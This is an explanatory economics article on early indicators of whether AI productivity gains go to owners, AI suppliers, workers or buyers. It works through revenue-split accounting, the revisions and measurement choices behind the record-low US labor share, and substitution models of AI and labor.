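# Early indicators that AI productivity gains are being captured rather than shared

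## Who can receive a productivity gain, and what a warning indicator must do

A productivity gain is an increase in output per hour of work. The standard American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which divides an index of output, adjusted for price changes, by an index of hours worked. Artificial intelligence raises productivity when people finish more work in the same time, and for some tasks it clearly does. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. The employer could use such a gain to raise wages, shorten hours or expand the business, or it could cut staff and keep the money.

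Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, value the time that AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. That is what the saved hours would cost in wages, and it doesn't mean that anyone has received the money. The paper also includes an index of how concentrated AI use is within each country, but use is a poor guide to who keeps the gain, because an accountant who works with AI all day may pass all of it on to an employer or a client.

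The dispute over AI and incomes is mostly about capture. A productivity gain is captured when most of it keeps going to a small group of owners or suppliers, and shared when it reaches workers, buyers or the public widely.

### Five places the money can go

Every dollar that a firm takes in ends up with somebody. Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Measuring Value Creation and Appropriation in Firms*, build a method on that fact. Revenue equals the sum of payments:

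pY = wL + rK + mM

Here p is the price and Y the quantity sold, w the wage and L the number of workers, r the return on capital and K its amount, and m the price and M the quantity of purchased inputs. Compare two years, and the identity becomes

ΔY/Y − s_L(ΔL/L) − s_K(ΔK/K) − s_M(ΔM/M) = s_L(Δw/w) + s_K(Δr/r) + s_M(Δm/m) − Δp/p

where each s is that group's share of revenue. The left side is the growth in output that extra workers, capital and materials cannot explain. The right side is a list of who got it: workers through pay, owners through returns, suppliers through their prices and buyers through a lower p, which is why the last term has a minus sign. Taxes come out of the owners' return, so governments make a fifth. The business school IESE, in its account of the method, also lists management as a group of its own. Most official statistics count executives' salaries as labor income,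 and a gain that went entirely into the chief executive's salary would therefore look like a gain to workers.

To see how differently these outcomes show up in the data, suppose ten workers earn $600 between them and make 100 units, which sell for $10 each. If we ignore materials, machinery and tax, the owners keep $400. The labor share, the percentage of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, is 60%. AI then lets the same ten people make 110 units in the same hours.

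| What happens next | Workers | Owners | AI supplier | Buyers save | Firm's labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and pay stay put | $600 | $500 | $0 | $0 | 54.5% |
| Pay rises 10% | $660 | $440 | $0 | $0 | 60% |
| Price falls to $9.09 | $600 | $400 | $0 | $100 | 60% |
| AI supplier charges $100 | $600 | $400 | $100 | $0 | 60% |

The labor share changes in only one row. Even in the row where pay rises, the owners take $40 of the extra $100. A steady labor share means that workers and owners split the gain in the old proportions. For workers to receive all of it, pay would have to reach $700 and the labor share 63.6%.

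When the price falls, the firm's books look exactly as they did before AI, with $1,000 coming in, $600 going to workers and $400 to owners. They don't show the $100 that buyers save. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms' incentives to automate, runs into the same problem. In its model, better AI lowers prices and each dollar buys more, so a welfare measure that adds up money flows understates what consumers gain. Only a price index shows this gain.

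When the gain goes to a supplier as a fee, it appears in the supplier's accounts. Labor share is measured against value added, which is revenue minus purchased inputs, so the firm has $1,100 − $100 = $1,000 to divide and its labor share stays at 60%. If the supplier spends $10 of its fee on wages, the two companies together have a labor share of $610 out of $1,100, or 55.5%, nearly as low as when the firm's owners keep the whole gain. If the supplier is foreign, the fee is an import and the national labor share does not fall. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, includes this flow of income abroad in a model of the whole economy, with a parameter for the fraction of automation profits that domestic households own.

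If the extra $100 goes to the owners and the government taxes a quarter of it, the public receives $25, but the labor share is still 54.5%. No single indicator covers every case, so anyone looking for capture has to read pay, prices, profits, suppliers' accounts and tax receipts together.

Lieberman and colleagues did something close to this for seven large US airlines from 1980 to 2010. Passengers received 83% of the total gain through lower real fares. Employees got 7%, fuel suppliers 4%, other suppliers 6%, and the providers of capital less than 1%. Between 2000 and 2010, however, fuel suppliers took about half the gain, as the average price of oil rose from $16.56 a barrel in 1999 to $71.21 in 2010. That decade looks much more like the AI supplier's fee. The researchers attributed most of the fuel suppliers' share in that decade to the market price of oil and little to bargaining. If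 compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models) stays scarce, its owners could likewise collect a large part of other firms' gains without driving an unusually hard bargain.

The airline results have two limitations. They treat a passenger-mile in 2010 as the same product as one in 1980, so squeezing more seats into a plane counts as a gain. They also measure changes rather than levels, which makes them sensitive to the starting year. Southwest was consistently profitable, but its owners appear to lose heavily in the 1980s because the airline began the period with a 13.4% profit margin, when American and United were losing money. Any indicator of capture that tracks changes has the same problem.

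This calculation can't be run on every company that uses AI because the data often aren't available. It needs separate prices and quantities for the product and for each input. Airlines publish most of these figures, but the same researchers had to leave suppliers out of their calculation for carmakers, and they note that this gap exists in most industries. Few companies report how much AI they buy and at what price. The remaining indicators are partial, and each covers only some of the five recipients.

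### Lasting capture and the reward for a risky bet

A firm that earns a high profit soon after a new technology arrives may hold a position that rivals cannot challenge, or it may be collecting the reward for a risky bet, in which case competition will erode the profit.

Suppose four companies each put $100 million into an AI product, and three lose everything. Their investors could have earned 10% a year elsewhere. For the four investments together to match that over five years, the survivor must turn its $100 million into $644 million, a return of 45% a year. A very large profit at the survivor in year three may therefore be ordinary compensation for risk, and an observer cannot tell from the profit alone. If the company still earns 45% in year ten, on new and much safer investments as well as the original one, risk no longer explains the return well. Economists call the excess economic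 rent, meaning income above what was needed to bring a worker, machine or firm into production.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a procedure for making this distinction. Under its guidance on market investigations, it compares a firm's profitability with its cost of capital, the return that investors require, and gives weight to both the size of the gap and how long it lasts. Business cycles, past innovation and superior efficiency can all raise profits temporarily. The CMA expects profits to take longer to return to normal where firms have made large, risky investments. In past cases it has looked at returns over about five years. A five-year period starting with ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would run until late 2027.

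The calculation also needs a value for the capital the firm employs, a problem that time does not solve. The CMA warns that in technology and knowledge businesses the book value may have little to do with the economic value, since accounts leave out much of what these firms have built. If capital is undervalued, an ordinary profit looks excessive. AI companies are close to the worst case because so much of their spending goes on research and software. A low profit is not reassuring either, because an inefficient firm can charge high prices and still earn little.

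The telecommunications boom of the 1990s shows how quickly the beneficiaries of a new technology can change. Capital spending by publicly traded US telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to figures that Marciniak takes from earlier research. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, while users kept the benefit of the fiber. An observer in 2000 could easily have mistaken the suppliers' revenue for a permanent share of the internet's gains. The parallel with AI is loose because AI chips lose their value much faster than fiber does, and much of today's spending comes from companies with large profits of their own.

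### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator is worth acting on only if it meets four conditions. It must appear soon after the event. It must be accurate, and later revisions must not change it much. AI must have caused the movement it shows. Firms must not be able to shift the number without changing who gains.

**Lag** is the time between an event and the publication of a statistic that shows it. The third quarter of 2026 ended on September 30. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first productivity estimate on November 5 and a revised one on December 8. Only the later release included profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations, which matter more for capture. The lag can also be longer, as when a 43-day government shutdown delayed the figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to The Productivity Institute, a British research body. Private data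 can help. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a dashboard, made with the research arm of the payroll company ADP, that tracks employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to AI. Its June 2026 edition is dated August 10, so its advantage is more in detail than in speed, and job counts do not show who received a gain.

**Reliability** covers both error and revision. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualized productivity growth in the third quarter at 3.6%. In December it raised the figure to 4.9%, mostly because it had raised its estimate of output. Growth over the full year changed much less, from 2.1% to 2.4%. Longer windows are steadier but take longer to show a change, so there is a trade-off between reliability and lag. Older figures also get revised. Quartz (2026) reported that growth in unit labor costs (hourly pay divided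 by productivity) for the last quarter of 2025 was revised from an initial 4.6% to 2.1%. The November update also cut 2025 productivity growth at nonfinancial corporations from 2.9% to 2.1%.

The September release put the labor share at 52.8% for the second quarter. The November release reported 53.0% for the third quarter as a record low, so the annual update between the two must have raised the second-quarter figure. Anyone who compared the two headlines would have seen a rise that was not in the revised series. Later releases will not correct any error in the estimated pay of the self-employed, because the Bureau has no direct figure for it and assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector.

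**Attribution** is probably the hardest test. Output per hour reflects investment, management, skills and the use of existing capacity as well as new technology. An article in Fortune (2026), drawing on an interview with the economist Gregory Daco, credits recent American productivity to a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending. On that reading, AI has so far brought little except more concentration, even though the labor share is at a record low. Money can also change hands without a productivity gain. In Lieberman and colleagues' figures for General Motors between 1988 and 1998, employees gained 29.6% and capital lost 31.3% before tax, while the company's total gain was only 4.5%. An equally large shift from employees to capital would look just like capture of a productivity gain. The usual remedy is to compare firms or occupations that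 use AI with similar ones that do not. A levy on AI companies would need this attribution, though a general tax on profits arguably would not.

**Manipulation** does not require fraud. If the owners who kept the extra $100 in the earlier example set up a software affiliate that charges their firm $100, the firm's labor share rises from 54.5% back to 60%, but the same people have the same money. A firm can also lower its share without changing anyone's income. If, before AI arrives, it moves four of its ten workers to a contractor that bills $240 for them, its labor share drops from 60% to 47.4%. Neither maneuver changes the national labor share as long as the affiliate and the contractor are in the same country. Both change the figures for single firms or industries, and the temptation to manipulate those figures grows once a tax or a rule depends on them.

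### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator moves before the outcome that people care about, and a lagging indicator moves after it, regardless of when the data are published. The labor share tends to lag because it measures income that firms have already divided. The ownership of compute might lead, since a few companies could control the supply for years before they use that position to raise fees. Early signals are wrong more often. For example, a firm whose costs fall before its rivals' costs usually earns more for a time, so the table row in which owners keep the whole $100 may describe only the first year, before the price falls.

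Work on banking crises has gone furthest with this problem. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2013) argue that a warning indicator should be judged by the decision it has to support, including whether its signal is timely and stable. They found that the gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend worked best at longer horizons, while the debt service ratio, roughly the share of income that goes to debt payments, worked best close to the crisis. For AI, ownership and market structure may similarly be better early indicators, and pay and prices better later ones. But indicators of capture would be harder to test. Researchers can count hits and misses for banking crises because the crises have dates, whereas capture sets in gradually and people can disagree for a long time about whether it has happened.

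The useful horizon is therefore years, not months or decades. Suppose hourly pay grows half a percentage point a year more slowly than productivity, and workers and firms face the same prices. A labor share of 60% then falls by 0.3 points in the first year. The Bureau's revision between November and December 2026 also lowered the third-quarter figure by 0.3 points, so a year of capture at that pace can't be distinguished from noise. After five years the drop is 1.5 points, which is hard to dismiss. After twenty it is 5.7 points, slightly more than in the example where the owners kept everything. By then the owners have also had two decades of extra income to buy more of the assets that produce it.

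In Bayraktar's model, the same technology can raise or lower household consumption, depending on how productive it is, how many workers it displaces, how quickly old equipment loses its value, and how widely households own the profits. A rough check against current data puts the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. The model compares long-run states and does not include timing, so it cannot be used to estimate how many years a government has before ownership becomes hard to change.

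## The labor share: how it is calculated and what it shows now

Dating the start of capture requires a long data series, and few go back as far as the labor share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has quarterly figures from 1947. The latest, 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, is the lowest in the series. The figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76% of GDP and excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households.

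### How the Bureau builds the series

The labor share is the compensation of everyone who works in the sector divided by the sector's value added, both in current dollars and with no deduction for depreciation. *Estimating the U.S. labor share* (Giandrea and Sprague, 2017) sets out the method. Compensation includes wages, benefits and employers' payroll taxes. Most of the data come from employers' tax returns. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a Commerce Department statistical agency, corrects them for underreporting and assigns the money to the quarter in which people earned it.

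The self-employed are harder. A plumber who owns a van earns a single sum, partly pay for work and partly a return on the van, and no record separates the two. The Bureau's assumption that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in their sector gives this formula:

labor share = (C + (C/H) × S) / PY

C is employees' compensation, H their hours, S the hours of the self-employed, and PY the value of output. Suppose employees work 90 hours for $3,600, the self-employed work 10 hours, and output is worth $7,500. Employees earn $40 an hour, and the Bureau credits the self-employed with the same rate, or $400 in total. The labor share is then $4,000 out of $7,500, or 53.3%. Counting only employees' compensation would give 48%.

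If the self-employed in this example made $300 from their businesses, the Bureau would still credit them with $400 of pay, which implies that their vans and tools earned minus $100. In the real data, the estimated pay of the self-employed exceeded their whole income in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 and in two more in 1991. After 1991 it fell steadily as a fraction of that income, so the Bureau's method counted a growing share of the income as a return on capital.

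The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, notes that self-employed income has been a fairly stable share of the total since the late 1980s, so the way it is split between labor and capital could produce a recent trend only if the split changed over time, as this one does. Giandrea and Sprague cite work by Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, who attribute about a third of the fall in the labor share up to the early 2010s to this assumption alone.

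The Bureau has a more careful annual series that estimates both the pay of the self-employed and what their capital should have earned, then scales the two so that they add up to the income the self-employed reported. When Giandrea and Sprague wrote, that series came out about 16 months after the end of the year. At that pace the 2026 figure would appear in spring 2028, too late for an early warning.

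### Pay, prices and productivity

The example shows that the top of the fraction is simply the average hourly pay of employees multiplied by everybody's hours. If w is that hourly pay, H all hours worked, P the price of output and Y its quantity, then

labor share = wH / PY = w / (P × Y/H)

Since Y/H is productivity, the percentage change in the labor share is approximately the growth of hourly pay, minus the growth of output prices, minus the growth of productivity. This is true by definition, so it is a useful check on any explanation of why the share moved. The table uses data the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November 2026, and every figure is a percentage change over a year.

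| Year to | Hourly pay | Output prices | Productivity | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.1 | −1.6 |

Subtraction gives −1.7 in the last row, while the published change in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis) is −1.6. The difference is due to rounding and compounding. These are percentages of the labor share itself, so a 1.6% fall from 53.9% lowers the share by about 0.9 percentage points.

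Productivity growth slowed from row to row, while price growth sped up and the labor share fell faster. If AI were raising output per hour and owners were keeping the gains, productivity should have grown faster than pay, and over these two years it mostly didn't. The labor share fell most in the second quarter of 2026, when output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, pay at 4.0% and productivity at 2.1%. That quarter accounts for about 0.6 of the 0.9-point fall.

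The third quarter of 2026 fits the AI explanation better. Prices rose at a rate of only 2.0% in the November data, and the December revision put productivity growth at 4.9% and pay growth at 2.8%. But a single quarter of productivity growth is weak evidence, and the same series showed 1.2% growth three quarters earlier.

The identity doesn't explain why prices rose faster than pay. Firms may have raised their markups, and tariffs also affect the price of output. The formula uses output prices, which rose 4.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the consumer prices that the Bureau uses to calculate real pay rose about 3.5%. Workers' purchasing power can therefore rise while their share of output falls, as happened that year.

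### From 63.9% to 52.7%

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 that the stability of labor's share was among the best-established facts in economic statistics, in both Britain and the United States. The U.S. share stayed roughly stable for another six decades, falling only about 2 percentage points between 1947 and the turn of the century, according to Giandrea and Sprague. It dropped below 60% for the first time in 2005, reached 56.0% at the end of 2011, and recovered to 58.4% by the third quarter of 2016. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that the share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020.

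The most quoted starting point for the fall in the labor share is 63.9%, for the first quarter of 2000. Popular Information, a newsletter, compared it with the 52.8% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published for the second quarter of 2026. Using the latest figure, the fall is 11.2 points. But the 63.9% comes from the Bureau's *Labor share of output has declined since 1947* (2017), and the Bureau has since revised its historical data. In the current data, the share works out at about 56.5% for 2017 as a whole, almost 2 points below the 58.4% that Giandrea and Sprague gave for the third quarter of 2016. A real drop that large in about a year is unlikely, so some of the 11.2 points may also be due to revision.

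Most of the decline also came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The indexes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in January 2026 imply that the labor share was about 54.6% in the first quarter of 2023, and that roughly five-sixths of the fall since 2000 had happened by then. The current wave of AI could explain at most the remaining 1.9 points, which were spread over three and a half years, and for much of that time firms were only starting to adopt it.

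Giandrea and Sprague report that the labor share began to fall late in the twentieth century in many other advanced economies as well as the United States. Karabarbounis and Neiman, whose work they summarize, studied data from more than 50 countries. They attribute about half of the decline to the falling price of investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and relatively less labor. An indicator of AI capture has to account for that older trend, which has persisted through several technologies and under very different labor laws.

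### Why the Commerce Department's figure is lower

Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department. Gross domestic income is the total income earned in producing GDP. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of it.

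The two agencies count different things. The BEA divides by the income of the whole economy, including income that involves almost no paid work, the largest source of which is probably housing. The national accounts treat homeowners as renting their homes to themselves and count that rent as income. ITIF, a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, points out that between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026 wages and salaries rose 68%, while rental income rose 92%. Payments that businesses make without getting anything in return, such as donations and unpaid consumer debts, rose 125%. The total also includes taxes on production, such as tariffs. Each of these can lower the BEA's labor share even if no firm keeps more of what its workers produce.

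The BEA also counts only employees' pay as labor income. It puts the earnings of the self-employed in a separate line, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts an estimate of their pay as labor income. But including government and nonprofit institutions raises the BEA's figure, because most of their measured output is the pay of their staff. The net result is a gap of about 3 points.

In FRED's annual *Shares of gross domestic income* data, the BEA's share fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 51.7% in 2022, 51.5% in 2023, 51.4% in 2024 and 50.9% in 2025. The Bureau's series also fell, so the decline is much less likely to come from the treatment of the self-employed. Most of the drop came between 2021 and 2022, before generative AI could have had any effect.

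The comparison with 1929 is weaker than it sounds. The share that year was 49.5% in the FRED table, very close to the latest quarter, but it was low partly because far more Americans worked for themselves then, many of them on farms, and none of their income counted as compensation.

### How far the first figures move

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) was among the outlets reporting a record low, with the labor share down to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025 from 54.6% the quarter before. In May, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026 and called it the lowest since 1947. The 54.1% could be a new low because the Bureau had by then revised the 53.8% upward.

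The size of the revision can be calculated from the published indexes, because the labor share equals unit labor cost divided by the price of output. In its June 2026 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the unit labor cost index at 122.6 and the price index at 127.7 for the third quarter of 2025, a ratio of 0.960. For the first quarter of 2026 the ratio was 0.950, and the Bureau gave a labor share of 53.7%. This implies a labor share of about 54.3% for the third quarter of 2025. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for the November release. Rounding in the indexes could shift these estimates by about 0.1 percentage points.

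| Quarter | First figure | Later figure | In the data of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2025 | 53.8% (January) | about 54.3% (June) | about 53.9% |
| First of 2026 | 54.1% (May) | 53.7% (June) | about 54.0% |
| Second of 2026 | 52.9% (August) | 52.8% (September) | about 53.4% |
| Third of 2026 | 53.0% (November) | 52.7% (December) | 53.0% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the "record" labor share of 53.8% up by half a point, then most of the way back down. It cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 54.1% to 53.7% within a month, but five months later the figure was about 54.0%. It first put the second quarter at 52.9% in August, then lowered that to 52.8% in September, before the annual update of the national accounts raised it by about 0.6 points.

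The second-quarter figure comparable to the third quarter's 52.7% is about 53.2%, so the labor share fell by about half a percentage point in three months, not the 0.1 point that the two headline figures suggest.

Most of the trouble comes from the pay data. The tax records that anchor the estimates arrive months after the quarter ends, and until then the agencies extrapolate. In January 2026 the Bureau cut its estimate of hourly pay growth in the second quarter of 2025 from 4.3% to 1.1%. In June it cut the figure for the last quarter of 2025 from 6.3% to 3.7%. The June cut explains most of the change in the following quarter's labor share, because a lower level of pay carries forward. Sethi's May newsletter post, *Productivity*, gives a labor share of 54.4% for the last quarter of 2025, while the June indexes imply about 54.1%. The estimate of pay growth in the second quarter of 2026 has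 already changed from 2.6% to 4.0% and then to 3.0%.

Output is revised as well. In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%. These are annual rates, so the revision raised the level of productivity by only about 0.3%. That lowers the labor share by less than 0.2 points, about half of the drop from 53.0% to 52.7%. The cut to second-quarter pay accounts for most of the rest.

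If capture lowered the labor share by half a point a year, or 0.125 points a quarter, the fall would take four quarters to exceed a revision of 0.4 points, the size of the June cut. It would be 0.375 points after three quarters and 0.5 after four. The Bureau publishes about five weeks after a quarter ends, so the wait would be about thirteen months. Exceeding a revision of 0.6 points, like the one to the second quarter of 2026, would take five quarters. If the starting and ending figures could each be wrong by 0.4 points in opposite directions, it would take seven.

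Even then the figure is not final, since the 2026 annual update revised figures as far back as 2021. But the decline of the last two years is too large to be a result of revisions. The share fell from about 54.5% in the third quarter of 2024, according to the November data, to 52.7% now, a drop three times the size of the largest revision in the table.

### The New York Fed's comparison with earlier cycles

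The labor share also moves with the business cycle, so it can fall without any new technology and produce a false alarm. Giandrea and Sprague averaged six recessions and found that the share fell by about 1.3 points in the three quarters after a recession ended, then held roughly level for the next five. Employers are slow to raise pay until they trust the recovery, and they don't have to while many people are out of work. That drop is larger than any change between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

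In *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Audoly, Guerin, Narayanan and Schuh of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked whether the latest decline is a new phenomenon. They compared how the share moved through the downturn and subsequent expansion in the periods that began in 1979, 1989, 2000, 2007 and 2019.

Before 2000, the labor share typically rose during a recession, fell in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. The path after the pandemic looked to them more like the older pattern. The share jumped, fell modestly and flattened out, ending 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. Judging by past cycles, they write, the expansion would have to last longer before the share rose again.

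They then asked whether the decline came from changes inside industries or from a shift of activity between them. If ω is an industry's part of total output and s is the share of that output it pays to workers, the change in the national share splits in two:

Δs = Σ ω × Δs (within industries) + Σ s × Δω (between industries)

The national labor share can fall even if no employer changes how it divides its income. In an economy that is half hospitals, which pay workers 80% of their output, and half chip factories, which pay workers 30%, the labor share is 55%. If chip factories grow to 60% of output, it falls to 50%. Capture by AI suppliers could look like this, since suppliers with small payrolls would make up a growing part of national output.

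The researchers split the decline in the payroll share, which excludes benefits, into changes within industries and shifts between them for 1999 to 2004, 2007 to 2012 and 2019 to 2024. In all three periods the decline came entirely or almost entirely from within industries. They also added up how far the output shares of 14 broad sectors had moved. The pandemic caused a spike that soon faded, while in the two earlier periods the movement kept growing. They conclude that the post-COVID decline resembles earlier ones and that there is little reason to expect it to end differently.

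This is useful but limited evidence about AI. It counts against the idea that a shift toward low-payroll technology industries had already pulled the labor share down by 2024. But the split ends that year, before the recent fall of 1.8 points had progressed far. Because it uses only 14 sectors, its "within" component also includes shifts between firms in the same sector. If one retailer with few employees takes customers from a hundred with many, the labor share of retail falls even though no retailer has cut pay. The same study mentions the rise of such "superstar" firms as one of the explanations in the literature.

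The comparison of cycles has held up less well. The researchers saw a share that had flattened, but it then fell from about 54.0% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7% in the third. There was reason to doubt the match with the older pattern even before the study appeared. The economist Jared Bernstein argues in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the share has been falling while unemployment is low, when workers usually have the bargaining power to push it up. Before 2000 it generally did rise in those conditions. Bernstein doesn't expect a reversal soon. If the New York Fed economists are right about the pattern, the share should start to rise as the expansion ages. Several more years of decline with low unemployment would look much more like the period after 2000, when the fall lasted.

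### When AI lowers the labor share

Economic theory gives a condition for AI to reduce the labor share, and it depends on how easily firms can replace workers with AI. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of capital relative to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the standard model with a constant σ, where each input earns what its last unit adds to output,

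capital's income / labor's income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is capital, L is labor and c is a constant. More capital always makes each unit of it less valuable. When σ is above 1, firms find so many uses for the extra capital that its total income still grows faster than labor's. When σ is below 1, the value of each unit drops so quickly that labor's share rises. At exactly 1 the shares don't move.

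If the stock of AI capital grows by a small percentage g while hours and all other capital stay the same, output rises by a × g and the hourly wage by a × g / σ, where a is AI capital's share of total income. The percentage change in the labor share is wage growth minus output growth. The table uses a g of 10% and an a of 14%, which is far more than AI earns today but makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

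| Elasticity σ | Output | Hourly wage | Labor share | Part of the gain that workers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +2.8% | +1.4% | about 105% |
| 1 | +1.4% | +1.4% | 0 | about 53% |
| 4 | +1.4% | +0.35% | −1.05% | about 13% |

In the last row, pay rises but the labor share falls, because workers receive only about an eighth of the gain. Starting from 52.7%, a fall of 1.05% is a little over half a percentage point, so it would take about a year to stand out from the revisions. Someone who watched only pay would see a small improvement throughout.

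The model also shows why pay alone can't show whether gains are being captured. The wage rises whatever the value of σ, as long as workers and AI are not perfect substitutes. A high σ makes the rise smaller, and only a comparison with output shows how much smaller. But the model assumes competition. A firm that gains the power to charge more can lower the labor share without any substitution, and hold down real pay at the same time.

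Economists disagree about whether σ is above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman's preferred explanation requires it, because cheaper capital reduces labor's share only if firms substitute toward it strongly enough. Robert Lawrence, whose argument Giandrea and Sprague also summarize, holds that capital and labor are complements, with σ below 1, and that the share fell because technology made workers more effective. He argues that one worker with better tools counts as more than one, so effective labor has grown faster than capital. When σ is below 1, the input that becomes relatively abundant, in this case labor, loses income share.

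Lawrence's account fits some uses of AI surprisingly well. An assistant that helps a customer-support agent resolve 15% more issues an hour makes the agent's labor more effective without replacing the agent. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI makes every hour of work 1% more effective while the stock of machines and buildings stays the same. With labor's share at 52.7%, output rises by about 0.53% but pay rises by only about 0.05%, so the labor share falls by nearly 0.5%. In this example, a technology that helps workers do their jobs reduces the labor share more, for the same gain in output, than the replacement technology in the last row of the table.

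The two cases differ in what happens when firms invest. In Lawrence's case, if firms add machines and buildings until capital has also grown by 1%, pay catches up with output and the labor share returns to where it started. If AI is a close substitute for workers, each new data center lowers the share further. A long investment boom should therefore help show which case applies, but only if markups and the business cycle don't move the share more than AI does.

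## Measurement choices that move the labor share

By the summer of 2026 the low labor share was national news. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reported that it was at its lowest point in almost 80 years, as more of the economy's gains went to corporations and investors. Over the next three months, several economists and think tanks objected that the official figure is misleading, while others used much the same data to defend it. These objections matter when the labor share is used as an early indicator, because some accounting choices lower it even when owners have gained nothing.

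### Where one dollar of income goes

DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, an article for the Tax Foundation, divide up US gross domestic income for the second quarter of 2026, which was about $32.2 trillion at an annual rate. Each dollar splits roughly like this:

| Part of income | Cents |
|---|---|
| Employees' wages and salaries | 41.5 |
| Employees' benefits | 8.9 |
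| Corporate profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
| Income of proprietors and partners | 6.7 |
| Depreciation | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports, minus subsidies | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

Employees receive 50.4 cents of each dollar, and commentators often assign the other 49.6 cents to owners. DiSalvo and York object that only the profits, interest and rent clearly belong to owners, and 3.6 cents of that is rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Proprietors' income is partly pay for their own work, depreciation covers the replacement of worn-out equipment, and the taxes go to the government. The parts add up to slightly more than a dollar because of rounding and because the breakdown leaves out the small losses of government enterprises.

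Leaving out depreciation and both kinds of tax reduces the dollar to about 73.8 cents. Employees receive 50.4 cents of that, or 68.3%. Another 22.6% clearly goes to owners, and the remaining 9.1% is proprietors' income.

This version of net income leaves out taxes as well as depreciation. If we deduct only depreciation, labor's share is about 61%, so the taxes account for nearly 8 points of the difference. DiSalvo and York also treat tax unevenly, counting profits after corporate tax but pay before workers' income tax. With the 2.8 cents of corporate tax put back, labor's share is 65.8% and the owners' share 25.5%. A cut in the corporate tax rate would also raise the owners' share on the Tax Foundation's measure, even if every firm still divided its revenue between workers and owners as before.

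Each of these deductions changes the labor share in the same way. If x is the fraction of gross income that we leave out, then

net labor share = gross labor share / (1 − x)

When the deducted item is a constant share of income, the correction raises the labor share by the same proportion every year and does not change the trend. A deduction can explain a fall in the labor share only if the item has grown as a share of income.

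### Depreciation and short-lived chips

Suppose firms switch to machines that add one cent to output and one cent to depreciation. Gross income rises from 100 to 101 cents, while everyone's pay, profit and tax stay the same. The gross labor share falls from 50.4% to 49.9%, but the net share stays at 68.3%. The gross share falls as much as the official share did between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though nobody has captured any gains.

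Something like this happened with computers. Bridgman (2014), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, points out that information technology loses its value quickly. As it gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and if they substitute toward it strongly enough, depreciation becomes a larger share of output. Between 1975 and 2011 the gross labor share of US corporations fell 9%, but the share net of depreciation and production taxes fell only 6%. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, found that the labor share of US corporations had fallen since 1975 by 4.7 percentage points gross and 2.6 net. In the average country the two measures fell by similar amounts, so the United States is something of an exception.

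AI chips could have a larger effect on the labor share than office computers because companies are buying so many and may replace them so soon. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), from the investment firm Research Affiliates, projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $650 billion on capital in 2026, up from $175 billion in 2023. If chips earn most of their return in three years, only about $215 billion of that adds to the companies' capital, and the rest replaces what has worn out. The addition is never more than 20% of spending if chips last two years, and it is still below 60% if they last seven.

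The official figures would not react to a change in how long chips last. As Karabarbounis and Neiman explain, the BEA uses a constant depreciation rate for each of more than 100 types of asset, mostly based on studies of resale prices. Total depreciation then changes only when firms buy a different mix of assets. If chips wear out faster than the BEA assumes, the accounts overstate owners' net income and the net labor share looks too low, which could cause a false alarm. If they last longer, some capture could go unnoticed. (Companies' own accounts have a similar problem with the lifetimes they assume for servers.)

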